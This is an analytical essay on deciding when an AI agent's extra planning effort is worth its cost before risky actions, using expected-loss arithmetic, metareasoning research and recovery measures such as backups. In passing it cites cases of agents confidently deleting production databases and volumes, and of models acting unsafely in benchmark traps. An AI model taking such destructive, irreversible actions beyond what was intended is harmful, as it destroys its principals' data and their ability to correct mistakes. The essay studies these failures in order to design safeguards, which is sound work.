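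Rough estimates of p and d are often enough, though nobody knows either value accurately. Comparing plans for the storage volume would still roughly break even if the estimate of p × d were 20 times too high. For the temporary file, the gain would have to be more than 1,000 times larger to cover the $246 cost of comparing. The agent needs careful estimates only for steps between these two cases. With the values of p and d used here, comparing breaks even when L reaches $24,600.

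Losses from wrong rejections are nearly four times the overhead of running the comparison, so making it more accurate would help more than reducing that overhead. Wrong rejections probably help explain why POLAR lowered the strongest models' scores on airline tasks. A strong model's first plan is usually good, so the comparison has few mistakes to catch and many chances to reject a good plan.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) measured a similar trade-off. On high-risk tasks, an agent with the full set of checks had a rate of wrongly passed results about 50 percentage points lower, but its success rate was also about 4 points lower. If a success was worth 1 unit, the checks were worth using when a wrongly passed result did more than 0.27 units of harm. If a success was worth 20 units, that threshold rose to 1.84, because each lost success was a larger loss.

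### What counts as the loss

The agent should include later effects in L. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit every later correction, so its harm extends over the whole course of events that follows. For example, if an agent deletes the shop's old database, the engineers lose the data and the ability to roll back when they find a fault the next day.

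L can be the difference between two expected losses. In the shop's cutover, the expected loss is $85,000 if the agent deletes the old database at once and $26,350 if it keeps a way to go back, so L is $58,650. If there is a 10% chance that the agent would have started with the first plan and a 90% chance that a comparison would correct that choice, comparing the plans saves about $5,280 on average.

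Suppose also that the comparison costs $500 and has a 5% chance of replacing a good plan with the phased move, whose expected loss is $16,374 higher. The comparison's total cost is $500 + 0.9 × 0.05 × $16,374, or about $1,240. It is therefore worth doing, though by a smaller margin than for the storage volume.

### Value of computation

The test is a simple case of an idea that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treated each piece of reasoning as an action that an agent can choose to take or skip. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes their measure, the value of computation, as follows:

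value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computing

The agent keeps computing as long as some further computation has positive value, then acts. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Eric Horvitz, Gregory Cooper and David Heckerman, 1989) had used a similar measure. It defined the expected value of computation as the gain in utility minus the loss in utility from the extra computing, for cases where the two can be added.

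Comparing plans for a live system can affect that system, whereas *Learning to select computations* assumes that a computation has no effect on the outside world. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies Russell and Wefald's principle to agents that operate computer screens, notes that an agent may have to interact with its environment to get information, and that a tool can return information and carry out actions at the same time. C therefore has to include any harm the tests might do.

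The second difference is that the classical theory assumes extra computing never makes a decision worse, apart from the resources it uses. This is true of an ideal reasoner, which can ignore unhelpful results. But a language model that compares five plans may reject the right one when it would otherwise have chosen it, which is why the test includes f and F.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gives a numerical example of a similar decision. After a failure, the robot can attempt a repair or ask a person first. If its diagnosis is right 40% of the time, attempting a repair has an average loss of 7.0 units and asking first has 5.4, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should attempt the repair. If the question itself adds 1 unit of loss, the robot should ask unless its accuracy is above 82%. At 6 units, that threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 units the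 robot should never ask.

### When the stakes are too high for a check

A larger possible loss doesn't always make a check more useful. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) considers an agent that can act on a stored fact, check it first, or not act.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone still uses the storage volume, a check costs $50 and is right 95% of the time, and leaving the volume alone costs $2,000. Under the paper's formulas, checking is then the best choice if a wrong deletion would cost between about $9,800 and $1.8 million.

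Below that range, the agent should delete the volume without checking, and above it, the agent should keep the volume. Even after a reassuring result, there is about a 0.1% chance that someone uses the volume, and 0.1% of $2 million is $2,000, which is already about the cost of keeping it.

### How shared errors lower d

The value of d depends on how differently the plans can fail. Suppose each of five alternatives has a 13% chance of exposing the problem with the first plan. If those chances are independent:

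d = 1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 50%

Plans that start the same way aren't independent. In *SIPO*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained search agents by branching from partly finished searches and comparing the results. For branches with a common beginning, they used the same formula for correlated errors that *Hidden Clones* applied to voting models. They estimated the correlation at 0.385 for branches that shared one step and 0.594 for those that shared four.

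At a correlation of 0.594, five plans are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That many would expose the problem roughly 19% of the time, so the average gain from comparing would fall from $5,000 to about $1,900. Fu and colleagues warn that the formula needs further checks before anyone applies it to a complete tree. Their agents were also answering factual questions, so the correlation between plans for a database could be quite different.

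The result is worse when every plan rests on the same false belief. If all five alternatives wrongly assume that the volume belongs to staging, d is close to zero and the comparison loses $246 on average. In this example, comparing costs more than it saves when d is below about 2.5%.

### Comparing three steps out of 200

One round of lookahead with five candidate actions takes seven model calls, while an ordinary step takes one. If an agent compares actions at every step of a 200-step task, it makes 200 × 7 = 1,400 calls. If it compares them at only three steps, it makes 197 + 3 × 7 = 218 calls, 9% more than an agent that never compares.

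Wrong rejections add up in the same way. If f is 10%, an agent that compares plans at all 200 steps will reject about 20 good actions, while an agent that compares them at only three steps will reject 0.3 on average.

Comparing plans at just a few steps works only if few steps are dangerous, and the best available measurement suggests that few are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 200-step task would contain one or two irreversible steps.

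Waghmare and Sufi, by contrast, rated 115 of 536 tools (21%) as irreversible. The two figures are compatible because an agent may read 50 files for every email it sends.

Anthropic's figure is only a rough guide. Claude assessed each call in isolation, and the call often didn't show whether someone had a backup or whether the action was part of a simulation. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents make many small edits that are easy to reverse, so the share could be much higher in fields such as payments. The data covers late 2025 and early 2026, and agents' work has changed since.

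The 0.8% also includes routine emails with little at stake, so the share of pivotal steps may be lower. But the figure may leave out the most dangerous calls if Claude mistook live deletions for routine maintenance.

### Branching where the model is unsure

Most methods for choosing where to branch pick steps where the model is uncertain or the problem seems hard. Li (2025) developed one, *Chain-in-Tree*, for mathematics problems because tree search is often 10 to 20 times slower than simpler methods. At each step, the program first checks whether branching is necessary, and if it isn't, the model adds a single next step.

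Li tested two ways of deciding whether to branch. In the first, a model reads the proposed step and makes the decision. This cut model calls, text and running time by 75–85%, often with little or no loss of accuracy. If ordinary tree search takes 10 to 20 times as long as a simple method, then with that saving it would still take roughly 1.5 to 5 times as long.

In the second, the model drafts several next steps and the program branches if fewer than half of them agree. This usually saved a lot too, but it was unstable in one to four of the 14 settings, where a few problems led to extremely long reasoning steps. The main tests used 100 problems from each of two sets of math questions, where a mistake has no consequences outside the test.

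Other methods save effort in similar ways. The method in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) gives more checks to steps where the candidates' scores suggest uncertainty. On competition mathematics, it used 44% fewer checks than the standard methods and was more accurate. *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents can often act without reasoning afresh, because their earlier reasoning still supports the next action. Skipping the unnecessary reasoning reduced computation substantially without lowering performance.

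These methods are good at saving computation on tasks where all mistakes are about equally serious. An agent that checked only whether its draft plans agreed could easily have missed the PocketOS deletion, because drafts based on the same mistaken belief would probably have agreed.

### Signals that reverse their meaning

Uncertainty is unreliable even as a guide to where extra computing helps. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested token entropy, a common measure of uncertainty that is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. They measured whether trying out several actions improved the final result, using three models in six settings, including coding, online shopping and fact-checking.

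On the fact-checking task FEVER, the correlation between entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the benefit of extra computation was −0.156 for the model Phi-3.5 and +0.428 for Llama-3.1. High entropy was therefore a reason to compare more with Llama, but a weak reason to compare less with Phi. When a program assumed the wrong direction for this relationship in settings with a strong signal, success rates fell by 23 to 37 percentage points, to below those of agents that never used the extra computation.

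The researchers' explanation is that a model can be uncertain for two different reasons. It may see several workable options, in which case trying them helps. Or it may lack a fact, in which case further attempts tend to build on the same gap. They describe the mixture with a simplified formula:

correlation ≈ β − (α + β) × q

Here q is the share of states where the agent lacks a sound basis for improving its action. The relationship is negative in those states, with strength α, and positive in the others, with strength β. If α and β are both 0.4, the correlation is +0.2 when q is 0.25 and −0.2 when q is 0.75. The same task can have a different q for different models, because one model may have learned a fact that another has to look up.

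An agent that doesn't know which environment a volume belongs to has the second kind of uncertainty. Until the agent looks this up, writing more plans won't raise d much.

The researchers' own method, DIAL, learns when extra computation helps in each setting. It picks steps at random, runs the ordinary action and the alternative from copies of the same state, and records which does better. A company could collect this kind of data using database branches.

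Fu and colleagues found a different weakness, which is that their program's score for choosing where to branch barely predicted where alternatives would lead to different results. The score was based partly on surprise, meaning how low a probability the model had given the generated text. Across the settings they recorded, the correlation between the score and how much the resulting branches disagreed ranged from −0.051 to 0.111. The analysis was exploratory and covered agents in training, so it may not apply to finished agents, but it gives no reason to rely on surprise to find a pivotal step.

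### Steps that change something

A program can instead check what an action does. *SABER: Small Actions, Big Errors* (2025), unrelated to the coding-agent benchmark also called SABER, separates steps that change the outside world from steps that only gather information. In its customer-service tasks, only 14–18% of steps changed state, for example by cancelling a booking.

The researchers counted how many more or fewer state-changing steps each run took than a successful run. Each extra or missing step was associated with 55–92% lower odds of success on airline tasks and 87–96% lower odds on retail tasks, although another passage in the paper gives 96% for one model on airline tasks. If an agent would otherwise succeed 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), a 90% reduction in the odds lowers its success rate to about 23%. Extra or missing information-gathering steps had much smaller effects, some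 too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of this difference arises because the benchmark scores airline and retail tasks largely by the final state of a database, so an agent that changes the wrong record will usually fail, while one that reads an extra record usually won't. The counts also show an association rather than a cause. The distinction between changing and reading data is still useful, because most real accidents with agents also come from changes.

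The safeguard asks the user to confirm each state-changing step, which is roughly one turn in six. It also reminds the model of the relevant rules and removes old material from its context. Together, these measures raised a Qwen model's success rate by a relative 28% on airline tasks and 11% on retail tasks. The combined result doesn't show how much the confirmations contributed.

Asking at one turn in six would interrupt a 200-step task more than 30 times. Many state-changing steps are also easy to undo, so this trigger works better as a first filter than as the final test for when to compare plans.

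### Uncertainty or stakes

The break-even test multiplies p by L, so it requires an estimate of both. An uncertainty signal gives at best some information about p. It doesn't measure L, which might be $20 for a file or $500,000 for a volume, and that difference alone changes the gain by a factor of 25,000.

The trigger should therefore start with how much the action could destroy and whether someone could restore it. A program can often estimate both from the tool, the system it acts on and the number of records affected. A trigger based on hesitation might never have run in the three well-known deletions, because the agents acted confidently on mistaken beliefs.

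Irreversibility alone doesn't make comparing plans worthwhile. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always requiring approval for irreversible actions, and lists scope, cost, novelty and the agent's confidence as further reasons to interrupt it. Always requiring approval is simple and safe for deleting a database, but for an agent that sends hundreds of routine emails a day, most of the approvals would fail the break-even test.

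*CASEL* (2026) comes closer to what the test needs. It multiplies the estimated chance that an action is wrong by a score for its consequences, which depends on the kind of action and how much it affects. If the product is too high, the program won't let the agent execute the action directly. Reversibility determines which ways of carrying out the action are available, separately from the score, so a confident model can't restore a way that the action's class rules out.

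The product will still be too low if the agent is confident but wrong. One remedy is to set a minimum p of, say, 1% for any high-stakes action. This doesn't seem excessive, since even the safest models in *DEPUTYBENCH* acted unsafely in 0.9% of suspicious cases. Those cases contained deliberate traps, so the figure isn't an estimate of everyday errors, but it is nine times the break-even p for the volume.

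The trigger can also raise some false alarms and still be worth using. Comparing plans for the storage volume gains $4,754 after costs, while a comparison at a harmless step wastes about $246. The company gains overall as long as the trigger raises fewer than about 19 false alarms for each dangerous step it finds. An agent that can't tell what an action would affect should treat the stakes as high until it finds out.

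Once a step has passed the stakes test, the agent's uncertainty is more useful for deciding what to do next. If the agent lacks a fact, it should look it up or ask. If it has the facts but sees several workable plans, it should compare them.

### Spending on recovery instead

A company could instead spend the money on delayed deletion, separate backups and narrow permissions. All three lower L for every plan, including plans that nobody compared because no trigger flagged the step.

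Suppose a separate backup and delayed deletion cost $3,000 a year. If they work, restoring the volume costs $10,000, and if they fail, the company loses the full $500,000. With a 90% chance that they work, the average loss from a bad deletion falls to 0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $59,000. The table gives the expected yearly cost for companies with one and ten such deletions a year, with all other values unchanged.

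| What the company pays for | One deletion a year | Ten deletions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Comparing plans | $5,246 | $52,460 |
| Backup and delayed deletion | $4,180 | $14,800 |
| Both | $3,836 | $11,360 |

If only one of the two can be bought, the backup is the better choice here, especially for the company with ten deletions, because its fixed price covers them all. It also works when the agent doesn't recognise the danger. If the trigger for comparing plans misses half of the dangerous steps, the comparison saves about half as much, but the backup is just as useful.

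Buying both saves only a little more than buying the backup alone, because the backup removes most of the loss that a comparison could prevent. If the backup always worked, L would be $10,000 and a comparison would save $100, less than the $246 it costs. In this example, comparing costs more than it saves once the chance that recovery works exceeds about 97%. Few companies can be that sure of a backup they have never restored, so testing the backup is probably a better first use of the money than comparing more plans.

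The benefit of narrow permissions is harder to estimate. A token that could manage only web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion with almost no downside. But in the database trials by Kaya and colleagues, restricted accounts did little to protect the original rows on PostgreSQL and MySQL. Permissions also take effort to maintain.

Recovery measures can't reverse some losses. A backup can't retract a leaked customer list or a settled payment, and a delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. L stays high for these actions however much the company spends on storage, so a trigger should flag them first.
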